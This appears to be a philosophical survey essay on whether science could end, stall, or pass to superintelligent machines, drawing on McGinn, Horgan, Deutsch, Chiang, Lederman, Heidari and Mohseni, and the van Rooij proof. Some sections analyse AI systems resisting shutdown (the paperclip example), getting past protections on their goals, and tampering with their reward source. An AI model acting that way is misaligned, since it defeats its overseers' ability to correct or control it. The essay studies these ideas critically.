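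The blog post *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2020) points out that Einstein later removed action at a distance from the theory of gravity. In general relativity, matter and energy warp spacetime, and the effects spread at the speed of light. Newton's generation lacked these concepts. Chomsky could answer that warped spacetime is no easier to picture than a force acting across a void, and the post concedes that it raises the new question of what spacetime is. Still, the absurdity that troubled Newton went away after a little over two centuries, which is a reason to be careful about calling any mystery permanent.

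Chomsky also criticises Deutsch, who holds that progress is unbounded once people have learned to look for good explanations. Chomsky replies that something can be infinite without including everything, just as there are infinitely many English sentences and none of them is Greek. His logic is right, so science could go on forever and still never reach certain truths, but this doesn't show that unreachable truths exist.

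Chomsky's suspected mysteries are closer to intelligence than McGinn's. They include free choice and the creative use of language, meaning people's ability to keep saying new things that suit the occasion. If people can never explain this ability, they may never have a theory of human intelligence. But Chomsky claims only that nobody knows whether these questions are within human reach, and he wants scientists to investigate the limits by experiment.

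### Horgan on findings that do not add up

In *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999), Horgan argues from the record of research rather than from limits on what minds can conceive. He surveys neuroscience, psychotherapy, psychiatric drugs, behavioural genetics, evolutionary psychology and AI, and finds a growing number of results but no theory that unites them. He calls this the Humpty Dumpty dilemma, because researchers can take the brain apart but can't put it back together, and each new finding adds another piece to fit in. For instance, they had found that different regions of the brain respond to colour, shape and movement, but could not explain how a person sees a single scene. His concern resembles the complexity brake, but he worries about whether the findings will ever be unified as well as how fast they arrive.

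Other sciences have been in a similar state and recovered. Chomsky's own essay describes how chemists built up a large body of results that physicists could not explain. As late as 1927, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that chemical laws could not at present be reduced to physical ones. Quantum theory soon connected the two sciences by changing physics, while chemistry stayed much as it was. Brain science may not follow the same path, but several decades without a unifying theory are weak evidence that none is possible.

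There may also be no unifying theory to find. Dennett's *Chomsky Contra Darwin* (1995) recalls a 1978 debate about AI at Tufts University, where Chomsky conceded that people might understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of improvised gadgets in the brain. He thought this would be a shame, because psychology would be interesting only if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or if it had no laws at all and could be studied only as novelists study people. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky replied that Chomsky had missed a third possibility, that psychology "could turn out to be like engineering".

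Minsky's suggestion greatly weakens Horgan's complaint. Mechanics understand cars even though no grand law explains how cars work. If the mind is a collection of gadgets, researchers might learn enough about the gadgets to design a system that thinks as well as a person, without ever having the kind of theory Horgan was looking for. This could take a very long time if there are many thousands of gadgets and each works differently.

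### Is the brain too complicated to understand itself?

According to a well-known saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. *Modern Adage* (O'Toole, 2016) traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson Pugh, with saying it around 1938. Others attribute it to the biologist Lyall Watson.

This argument assumes that a mind can understand only things simpler than itself. But we can understand a thing without holding every detail of it in mind. Nobody could memorise every connection in a brain, but nobody could track every detail of a burning log either. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that we know what fire is and how to make it, even though we may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float away. The same page gives the example of a car's differential, the gears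 that let two wheels turn at different speeds. A simple model predicts how the gears turn while ignoring the slow wear on their teeth.

A theory can be far smaller than the thing it explains because it leaves out most of the detail. A system can also contain a description of itself without paradox. For example, programmers have written short programs that print their own complete text.

The saying is also about a single brain working alone. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) argues that language lets every human brain benefit from the work of others, so that comparing our brains with those of birds or dolphins is "almost beside the point". Tools also extend what a brain can do. In his review of McGinn, Dennett doubted that an unaided brain could manage even long division. If thousands of specialists each understood part of the brain, and computers kept track of how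 the parts interact, their combined knowledge might be enough to build something that thinks, even if no one person understood it all.

Extra people and computers help when there is too much for one person to understand. But McGinn worries that people lack the right kind of concept, and if everyone lacks it, a larger team will too, just as a thousand rats would do no better than one in a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers. Dennett answers that language and culture also produce new concepts. He notes that people now easily understand ideas that geniuses of their grandparents' generation could not have thought of.

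### The case that intelligence can be understood

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that people will eventually be able to understand intelligence, although scientists are nowhere near doing so now. One reason it gives is that behaviour has regularities well above the level of neurons. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke in the same words, which suggests that their brains are repeating the same calculation. Your mother can also predict your behaviour better than the best formal model of a brain can, so she must know something about how you work, even if she couldn't write it down.

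Another reason is that parts of a theory already exist. People prefer simple hypotheses, for example, but it is hard to say what makes a hypothesis simple. "My neighbour is a witch" sounds simpler than the equations of electromagnetism. The Solomonoff prior, a result from the mathematics of computation, measures a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of a computer program that generates its predictions. Each additional binary digit in the program halves the hypothesis's weight before anyone looks at the evidence. The equations fit in a short program, but the witch hypothesis would need a very long one. This understanding is real but limited, because no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, and the prior doesn't explain how a person thinks of a hypothesis in the first place.

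The regularities are good evidence that there is something to understand. McGinn would agree, since he too believes that the mind has a natural explanation, but he doubts that people can grasp all of it. The usual appeal to history can't rule this out, because any question permanently closed to us would still be on the list of unsolved problems. Scientists did explain life, although Lord Kelvin was still defending a "vital principle" in 1903, but solving some problems doesn't show that we can solve them all. The partial successes are better evidence, but they are in explaining reasoning, not consciousness.

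### What closure would mean for superintelligence

McGinn is fairly optimistic about the parts of the mind that matter most for building one. He thinks people are good at explaining actions by beliefs and desires, and "not entirely out of our depth" with theories of language. His pessimism is about consciousness, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require. To get from McGinn's conclusion to the claim that nobody can build a superintelligence, one would have to add two premises:

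1. Nothing can think as well as a person without being conscious.
2. Nobody can build a conscious system without being able to explain consciousness.

Philosophers disagree about the first premise. The second is hard to accept even if McGinn is right about everything else. Conscious animals evolved without anyone understanding how consciousness works, and if P is a fairly simple natural property, engineers might give it to a machine by accident and have no way of telling that they had. Chomsky's doubts don't depend on the first premise, because they concern thinking itself, but they too rule out a superintelligence only if building one requires a theory of thinking.

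A superintelligence might be able to explain consciousness even if people can't. McGinn distinguishes problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that only some kinds of mind can't solve, and he leaves open which kind consciousness is. He says greater general intelligence would not be enough, however large our descendants' frontal lobes become. The solver would need concepts of the brain and of consciousness that don't come from perception or introspection, just as our concepts of numbers seem not to. A system that learned to think from human writing might well inherit human blind spots, while one that formed its concepts another way might not. Chomsky allows that a "differently structured intelligence" might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we are stuck. But a machine could surpass people in *virtually* all domains and still be unable to explain consciousness, in which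 case scientific inquiry would not be complete.

If the machine did find the answer, McGinn's definition implies that people could not understand it, because closure covers understanding a theory as well as discovering it. Vlerick and Boudry allow for a middle case in which people can state, test and use the theory but never feel that they grasp it. A machine's theory of consciousness might predict from a brain scan what a person will report feeling, and people could check the prediction by asking that person. They could not check a prediction about a bat this way, because a bat cannot report what it feels. A theory of intelligence would be easier to check, since engineers could build a system based on it and test how well the system thinks.

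## Philosophical arguments on whether inquiry would finish, stop or go on without people

However a superintelligence is built, its arrival would leave open what happens to inquiry. John Horgan thinks few great discoveries remain for people or machines to make. Telmo Menezes, a computer scientist, argues that a machine able to rewrite its own goals would end up doing nothing. Ted Chiang and the philosopher Harvey Lederman imagine research continuing without human researchers, and several recent writers disagree about whether that would still be science.

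### Horgan's case that great discoveries are finite

*The End of Science* is about what Horgan calls pure science, the attempt to understand the universe for its own sake. In an interview thirty years later, Flux's *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026), he said he had left out applied science because he thought it too hard to predict.

*Why I Think Science Is Ending*, Horgan's summary of his book, argues that social, economic, physical and cognitive limits all hold science back, but that the greatest barrier is its past success. Scientists already have a map of reality that runs from quarks to galaxies, and a history that runs from the big bang to *Homo sapiens*. Horgan thinks both are essentially true and will still be so in a thousand years. If so, nobody can make those discoveries again, and later researchers can only fill in details or find uses for what is already known.

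Horgan says that scientists who want more than that turn to "ironic science", speculation that may be fascinating but never converges on the truth because nobody can test it. His main example is superstring theory, which says that matter consists of vibrating strings. A string would be as small compared with a proton as a proton is compared with the solar system, and physicists would need a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around to look for one directly.

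A superintelligence would remove only some of these obstacles. It could think of theories that no person would, and it might do research far more cheaply. It could not make the accelerator smaller, though it might notice an indirect test that physicists have missed. It also could not change how much has already been discovered. According to the physics blog Backreaction (2018), the book's question is whether science is stuck because people have found everything that can be found, or because their minds aren't good enough to go further. More intelligence would help only in the second case.

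People often reply to Horgan that physicists also thought they were finished in the 1890s. In a lecture at McGill University, also called *The End of Science* (Horgan, 1997), he said this story is false because physicists were then still arguing about whether atoms exist. He added that a century or so of rapid progress is a poor reason to expect progress forever, because it may have been a fluke. This is fair, but a few decades without a revolution in physics are an equally poor reason to expect no more revolutions.

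The discoveries made since 1996 are a better test. Why Evolution Is True's *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against "consilience"* (2021) lists dark matter, dark energy and the Higgs boson. The Higgs boson and dark matter fit Horgan's thesis, since physicists predicted the Higgs in 1964 and astronomers had evidence for dark matter long before his book came out. Dark energy is a much more serious counterexample. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and cosmologists now think that whatever causes this makes up most of the universe's energy. Scientists' picture of the universe in 1996 was therefore less complete than it seemed, although Horgan can call dark energy a detail because the big bang theory survived.

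Horgan has not retracted anything. He told Flux that he had not been pessimistic enough, although he sees a couple of reasons to hope for revolutionary advances.

### Machine science and the cosmic computer

Horgan ended his survey of the sciences with a chapter on machines, based on conversations with several people who expected them to continue the search for knowledge. In a passage reprinted in *Scientific Rebel Freeman Dyson Dies*, he wrote that as human science fades, anyone who wants that search to continue must put their faith in machines, because only they can overcome our weaknesses "and our indifference".

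Marvin Minsky, whom Horgan visited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1993, said that if human scientists got stuck, they could build smarter machines to carry on. Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, and Minsky called him a racist. Horgan later republished the profile as *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026). Their quarrel is an early version of the dispute about exclusion, because they disagreed about whether it matters who makes the discoveries. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Horgan that intelligent machines would pursue basic knowledge for its own sake.

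According to Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined in 1988 that intelligence would spread until it had turned the whole universe into one mind. He guessed that this mind would be a scientist, whereas the novelist Olaf Stapledon had supposed it would be an artist who creates universes.

Horgan (2026) doubts that even this scientist would succeed. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, he recalls a drug trip in 1981 during which he became an all-powerful computer at the end of time. He thinks that such a computer would eventually try to find out why there is something rather than nothing, and would go mad because the question has no answer. He admits that this is a guess and that he was on drugs during the experience.

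A more sober argument supports the same conclusion. People usually explain why a thing exists by pointing to something else, such as a cause or a law of nature. If the question is why anything exists at all, whatever they point to is part of what needs explaining. More intelligence doesn't help with this obstacle. Somebody might still make progress by showing that the question is confused or that something had to exist.

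Even if the question is unanswerable, the computer could go on working on other questions. One unanswerable question also would not prevent inquiry from being completed, because completion requires only that inquirers have found everything that can be found or is worth finding. Horgan took a very similar position in 1997, saying that science "can never be complete" in the sense of answering every question, but that its great discoveries may still be over.

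Some of the questions he called unanswerable may be answerable. He argued that nobody can work out how likely life was, because we have only one history of life and statistics require more than one case. But a superintelligence that made living cells from simple chemicals in thousands of ways would have thousands of cases. These would give a much better idea of how easily life can begin, though they would not show what happened on the early Earth. The origin of the universe looks harder, since nobody knows how to run that experiment.

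### Arguments that knowledge has no end

Dyson told Horgan in 1993 that the search for knowledge would never end because knowledge is infinite. He based this partly on Gödel's theorem, which implies that no fixed set of axioms can settle every question in mathematics. Since the laws of physics are mathematical, he thought it plausible that physics is open-ended too.

That step is doubtful. The rules of chess are short and complete, but nobody will ever finish working out what follows from them. Physics could be similar, with a final set of laws and endless consequences. Physicists might then have no more laws to find, even though mathematicians would always have something to prove.

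Inquiry also needs somebody to carry it out. Dyson tried to show in a 1979 paper in *Reviews of Modern Physics* that intelligence could survive almost indefinitely in a universe that expands forever, provided that it used energy more and more sparingly. The discovery of dark energy made this much less likely. If the expansion keeps accelerating, distant sources of energy move out of reach and the universe never cools below a certain temperature, which limits how far a thinking system can reduce its energy use. Inquiry would then end eventually, but so far in the future that it hardly matters to the present question.

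Deutsch reaches Dyson's conclusion with a different argument. As Horgan summarises *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch holds that knowledge has no bounds and that no problem is insoluble. Deutsch reasons that if the laws of physics do not forbid something, only ignorance can prevent it, and people can remedy ignorance by creating knowledge. This is a good argument against calling a problem insoluble merely because it has lasted a long time. It is less effective against Horgan's example of superstrings, because an accelerator 1,000 light years around may break no law of physics and still never be worth building. Some knowledge may also be permanently lost, such as the exact words of an unrecorded conversation.

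The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended Kant's principle that every answer in science raises new questions. New answers bring new concepts, which make it possible to ask questions that nobody could have asked before. In Rescher's example, Newton could not have wondered whether plutonium is radioactive. If the principle always holds, a superintelligence that answered questions a million times faster than people would also raise new ones a million times faster.

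Horgan accepted in 1997 that answers raise new questions, but he said that most of these concern details, such as whether our ancestors began to walk upright three or four million years ago. Others, he said, are profound but impossible to answer, such as what came before the big bang. His reply is too sweeping, because the question of what makes the universe's expansion accelerate is profound and astronomers are collecting evidence on it now. However, Rescher's principle implies only that questions never run out, and it doesn't show how important they will be.

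Simple arithmetic shows how both men could be right. Suppose discoveries continue forever, but each is half as important as the one before. Their total importance never reaches twice that of the first, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 2. If importance falls more slowly, so that the tenth discovery is a tenth as important as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as important, the total grows without limit, though more and more slowly. Nobody can measure the importance of discoveries well enough to say which pattern, if either, science follows.

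Bostrom takes an intermediate view in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved humanity's practical problems. He suggests that the most interesting discoveries could run out while lesser ones continue. For example, people can discover only once that all living things share ancestors, but they still have the family relationships of millions of species to work out. A superintelligence would bring this about sooner because it would make the great discoveries quickly, leaving a very long time for small ones. Whether this counts as completion depends on how small a discovery can be and still be worth making, which Horgan and a beetle enthusiast would judge differently.

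### Why a superintelligence might stop looking

Abandonment requires that questions remain and that no person or machine pursues them. It may seem unlikely, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. Bostrom's example is a machine built to make paperclips. Even without curiosity, it would have reason to study physics, because it would need to know about metals, energy and machinery. It would also need to know about anyone who might try to switch it off.

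Decision theorists measure this kind of reason by the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by finding something out before acting, minus the time and other resources spent finding it out. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision-maker should never expect to do worse by getting information that takes no resources to obtain. Information that does take resources may or may not be worth getting.

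Suppose the machine can make 100 tonnes of paperclips with its present method. An experiment has an even chance of revealing a method that makes 130 tonnes, but running it uses up resources that could have made 5 tonnes. The expected output with the experiment is 115 − 5 = 110 tonnes, so the machine should run it. After many such improvements, its method might come within 1 tonne of the physical maximum. Another experiment that used the same resources would then give up 5 tonnes to gain at most 1, so the machine should stop experimenting and make paperclips.

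The same reasoning applies to safety. A machine with rivals has good reason to study them and to develop better technology than theirs. Once it has no rivals and its goals are secure, much of that reason disappears. It may never disappear completely, because the machine can't rule out unknown dangers, and a machine that expects to last billions of years should worry about small risks. But investigating dangers is only a small part of science. The paperclip maker, for example, would never have much reason to decipher Linear A, a script from ancient Crete that nobody can read.

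A machine that valued knowledge for its own sake, as Dyson and Moravec expected, would not stop for these reasons. Neither would one that answered whatever people asked, as long as people kept asking. Whether machines would abandon inquiry therefore depends on their goals, and an extremely intelligent machine could have neither of these goals. People could also keep investigating the questions that machines ignored, unless the machines prevented them or people had also lost interest, which was Horgan's worry.

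### Menezes on machines that rewrite their own goals

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a designed superintelligence would stop even if its designers gave it a goal that required endless research. He treats intelligence as the ability to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. In his example, a program solves a puzzle by sliding eight numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three grid with one gap. After *n* moves, the program's score is 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order and −*n* if they are not. The program can finish in two moves from his starting position, so its best possible score is 98.

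Menezes then also lets the program replace its scoring rule with one that always gives an infinite score. Infinity is more than 98, so the program changes the rule and leaves the tiles as they are. It has no reason to do anything else, because no action could raise its score. He concludes that any designed superintelligence would sooner or later find this option and become inert.

The argument needs at least five assumptions:

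1. The system always does whatever gives it the highest score.
2. It can get past every protection that its designers put around the scoring rule.
3. It judges a new rule by the score that the new rule would give.
4. No evolutionary process eliminates systems that stop working.
5. Conscious beings, if the system is one, have no motives that a utility function leaves out.

Menezes states all of these except the third, which is built into his example and is the most doubtful. The program compares a score of infinity under the new rule with 98 under the old one. But a system whose goal is to have the tiles in order would use its present rule to judge the change. It would predict that the tiles would stay out of order, give that outcome a negative score and reject the change. Similarly, most parents would refuse a drug that made them perfectly happy and indifferent to their children, even if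 they believed it would work.

The third assumption might hold for some machines. Engineers often train AI systems with a numerical reward, and a system trained this way might come to want the reward itself, which it could get by tampering with the reward's source. Even this system might not become inert. If it wanted a high reward at every moment for as long as possible, it would have reason to protect its hardware and electricity supply, and therefore to learn about whatever threatened them. Menezes avoids this problem by making the new score infinite and constant, so nothing could improve it.

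He defends the second assumption by definition, saying that a superintelligence can always find methods that human designers cannot foresee. But some things are impossible at any level of intelligence. If someone scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message and then destroys the key, no intelligence can recover the message from the scrambled text. We don't know whether anyone could protect a utility function that well, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't settle the question.

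The fourth assumption limits the argument's scope. Menezes says that evolving systems must in effect aim to persist, as animals do, because those that stop trying die out. Such systems would go on needing knowledge. He adds that a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it found a way to alter its own goals, and that protecting its goals better makes this more likely. Human customers might have a similar effect, because a company whose machine went inert would presumably treat this as a fault, switch it off and build a different one. So even if Menezes is right about each designed machine, inquiry would stop only if everybody gave up on making a better one.

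### Human scientists after superhuman ones

If inquiry continues, people may lose their part in it. Chiang's story about this takes the form of a journal editorial. In it, metahumans share their findings by "digital neural transfer", directly from one brain to another, which human brains can't receive. Journals print translations into human language, but even the most brilliant human readers find them puzzling.

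The human scientists who haven't left the field have turned to hermeneutics, or interpretation. Some decipher metahuman publications, and experiments have recently confirmed one decipherment of ten-year-old work on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others take metahuman devices apart to find the physical principles behind them. A third group uses a portable neutrino detector, itself a metahuman device they don't understand, to observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a huge particle collider under the Gobi Desert.

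The editorial repeats a common complaint that interpretation is like studying how to smelt bronze when steel tools are for sale. It replies that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did, and that people may think of applications metahumans would overlook. One such application would be a therapy that gradually raises an adult's mind to the metahuman level. The existing gene therapy works only on embryos, and metahumans might never think to look for another.

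That is a good reason to continue, but it depends on metahumans not knowing or caring what people want. A superintelligence that understood human wishes would think of the therapy too. The other reply avoids this weakness. Chiang's scientists form guesses about things they did not make and test them by experiment, which is also how astronomers study stars. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, calls the story's world "oddly familiar".

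In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) gives another reason to think people would keep a role. He argues that human success comes less from individual intelligence than from culture that accumulates over generations. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and everyone on board died. About fifty years later Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived, because the Netsilik Inuit taught him many of the skills he needed. Levy thinks machines would need a culture of their own to become really formidable, and that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. On his view, machines would therefore have a reason to keep human thinkers around.

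The weak point is the last step. Machines could build other machines that think differently from them, perhaps more differently than people do. A different opinion is also useful only if it is right often enough to be worth checking. Asimov Press notes that teams of people and computers once beat computers alone at chess, but that after 2017 a human partner added nothing.

In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, asks how bad it would be to lose this role. He says he grew up believing that a discovery is one of the best things a life can contain. Discoveries are also scarce, because nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen. Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to reach the South Pole a month after Amundsen. If machines make all the discoveries, nobody will be able to live the kind of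 life Lederman was taught to admire.

Lederman decides that this would not make the world worse overall. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had been worth less, since he still saved a great many people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what comes of it, such as the joy of making it, the understanding it brings or the problem it solves. He compares what he would feel to the sadness of people in an Italian valley whose dialects are dying out, but who still would not want to return to poverty.

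The penicillin example shows that coming first isn't what matters, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Fleming's work still saved lives because the alien kept the discovery to itself. A superintelligence's drug would already be in pharmacies, and a person who rediscovered it would save nobody. Lederman accepts this in the rest of the essay, where he imagines a future in which people do no necessary work and inquiry offers them only joy and understanding.

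Lederman agrees that understanding some truths is good in itself, even for someone who learns them from a machine, but says this doesn't console him, because he was trained to produce knowledge and not merely acquire it. He also shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that people will understand a superintelligence, however kind it is, no better than cockroaches understand people. That would be worse than coming second, as Scott did at the South Pole, because people might never understand what the superintelligence had discovered.

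### Whether people could follow any explanation

Deutsch thinks Hofstadter's fear has no basis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can understand anything that any mind can. Again relying on the universality of computation, he argues that if people can create explanations at all, a superintelligence can differ from them only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with technology.

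Deutsch's argument depends on what counts as understanding. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out every step of a superintelligence's calculation by hand, but might understand it no better than someone copying out a text in a language they don't know. Deutsch would say that the person could then guess what the steps are for and improve the guesses by criticising them, which is often how people come to understand things. But the universality of computation doesn't guarantee that this will work, and McGinn and Chomsky doubt that people would always succeed.

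Reading time is a more practical difficulty. Asimov Press mentions a story by Steven Peck in which AI produces eight million physics papers a day. If each paper had 5,000 words, about a third of a million people would have to read full time to keep up with the output. Even if every paper were intelligible, as Deutsch believes, physicists would still not know what was in most of them.

Matthew Carter, the computational biologist who wrote the Asimov Press essay, proposes a "translation layer" between machine science and human science, with AI systems designed to explain findings instead of making them. A good summary of a thousand papers would help readers cope with the volume of research. But readers who can't follow the original work can't check whether a translation is accurate, only whether its predictions hold. Chiang's scientists, for example, can confirm a decipherment by experiment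 but can't compare it with what the metahumans meant.

Carter also argues that people can't use findings that nobody can interpret, because the findings have to pass through human laboratories, clinics and regulators. His own example, the diabetes drug metformin, suggests otherwise. Doctors have prescribed it for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. Regulators need evidence that a drug is safe and effective, and clinical trials can provide this even when nobody can explain how the drug works.

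### Answers or human understanding

Would science end if machines found answers that worked but that people couldn't explain? The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker says that whether AI ends science depends on what science is, and that nobody knows what it is. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, Walker (2025) grants that if science is only a sequence of observation, hypothesis, test and analysis, machines will probably take it over, since they can already perform many of these steps. But she follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in rejecting a single scientific method. Historically, she says, scientists made their discoveries first and described their methods afterwards.

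Her argument gives good reason to doubt that a machine following today's methods could replace scientists, but much less reason to doubt that a superintelligence could, because a superintelligence would presumably also be better than people at inventing methods.

In their Nautilus essay, Kempes and Krakauer accept that machines might do everything useful that scientists now do. They compare this to the arrival of aliens who already know what scientists hope to discover. Scientists would have to learn to communicate with the aliens, then spend perhaps generations learning what the aliens know. Kempes and Krakauer add that early Western scientists believed God already had all the answers, and that this belief encouraged them because it suggested there were rules to find.

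They also argue that people keep practising a skill after machines make it useless. Crowds still watch marathon runners take two hours to cover a distance that a fast car covers in about 12 minutes. Swiss watchmakers nearly went out of business after Seiko introduced the quartz watch in 1969, then recovered by making increasingly ingenious mechanical watches, though these were less accurate than cheap quartz ones. So a skill can survive without being useful, but runners and watch collectors pay for most of what they enjoy, whereas governments pay for telescopes and particle accelerators, partly because they expect useful results. Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, objected that people watch a high jump to see a human being do it, but with intellectual work they are interested in the product. Lederman replied that people might come to value such work differently.

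Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and her philosopher colleague Aydin Mohseni make the most detailed case for human science in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the main tasks of research. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but doesn't explain why the answer is correct. They think we should use its answers, but nobody could say why a vaccine it recommended worked, or continue the research if the oracle were taken away. We would lack something that science exists to provide, which they call "durable, collective human understanding". It is collective because no one person has to understand everything, and durable because each generation has to pass on the ability to explain and challenge claims, which a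 library of results can't do.

From this they derive a test with two parts for deciding whether to delegate a research task to AI:

1. *Human understanding.* The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and dispute the resulting claims without the AI, and must keep the skills to do so.
2. *Human direction.* Accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

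The test gives different results for similar-looking tasks. In a systematic review, researchers can let AI search for and screen papers, because most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. In ethnography, where a researcher lives among the people being studied, the relationship is the method, so replacing the researcher would change the study. The result depends on whether people can answer for the work without the AI. The paper itself is an example, as Heidari discloses that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, suggested the wording of the test, which she adopted with minor changes.

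The second part of the test would apply even to an AI that knew perfectly what people value. Heidari and Mohseni compare this case to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from people having deliberated and voted. The argument is persuasive for large decisions about what to investigate with public money, but less so for the thousands of small choices in any research project, many of which Heidari and Mohseni allow researchers to delegate.

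For people, Chiang's metahuman science would fail both parts of their test, because they can neither explain its results nor choose its questions. Failing the test would not stop anyone from using metahuman medicine. Heidari and Mohseni separate *verified* findings, whose correctness somebody has checked by an accepted method, from *understood* ones, which people can also explain, defend and dispute. A treatment that works in clinical trials can go into use as verified but not yet understood, as lithium did, while researchers try to explain it. Chiang's hermeneutics also tries to explain findings already made, and Heidari and Mohseni would have funders pay for such work.

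Other writers don't require the understanding to be human. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) want to turn aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into goals that don't centre on people and that a computer can pursue. If they succeed, a machine could understand its discoveries as well as make them, and science would lose only its human members. Heidari and Mohseni are willing to consider AI systems as possible members of the scientific community, but they deny that a machine's understanding would be enough, because people could not use it to dispute or correct what was being done to their world.

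Much of the dispute about exclusion is therefore about what science is for. Minsky and Horgan could have agreed on every fact in Chiang's story and still disagreed about how well science was going. Someone who wants science to supply answers would say it had never gone better, while someone who wants people to understand the world would say it had almost stopped, except among the interpreters. Experiments can't settle which aim to have, but they can show how far people are able to follow what machines find. If Deutsch is right about that, both aims could be met, though perhaps not at the same speed.

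Heidari and Mohseni argue that human understanding is worth preserving as a safeguard, even for people who care only about answers. An AI that has always been right may fail in a new field, or may not share our aims, and people who understand nothing of its work have no independent way to notice. They concede that this argument would be weaker if someone could verify the AI's reliability and aims without relying on the AI itself. They also concede that research which preserves human understanding may be slower, and that people could die because of the delay. In emergencies, they would let AI do the research alone if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically to allow it, researchers disclose it, and explaining the results gets priority afterwards.

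## Mathematical proofs about imitating human thought and about unanswerable questions

In 2024 six researchers published what they called a proof that building a human-like mind is infeasible. Much older theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing show that no single method can answer every mathematical question. People have used these theorems to argue that machines cannot match human mathematicians and that inquiry can never finish. Most of the mathematics is correct, but people dispute whether it applies to real minds and real science.

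### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists because the paper grants that human thinking is a form of computation.

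Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours were human-like in each situation, a program that chose at random would be right 1% of the time, and hers would have to do a little better. If *n* binary digits describe a situation, the required margin can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². Her method for finding the program can sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success is also above a limit of this kind.

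Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that this task is *intractable*. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. The theorem places AI-by-Learning among the "NP-hard" problems, for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most experts believe none exists, but this is unproven, so the conclusion that the task is intractable depends on that belief being correct.

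The proof works by *reduction*, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the solver receives examples, each a string of binary digits labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label from its string, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard.

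Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new examples. If a perfect program exists, her method should produce one that beats chance after enough attempts. If no short program beats chance, hers can't either. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so she can't have such a method.

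Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" that look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could make the pieces and assemble them quickly would have solved the intractable problem.

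### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof starts with samples of human behaviour, but its reduction needs a method that can learn from almost any source of examples, including the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail completely on those. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had long accepted, and leaves open whether a fast method can learn how people behave.

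He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The proof would apply equally to the trivial task of telling light images from dark ones.

The paper's only restriction on the source of examples is that a computer must be able to generate them efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows far too much, including behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to work backwards from the result. Human behaviour has much more structure. Chess players almost always make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar.

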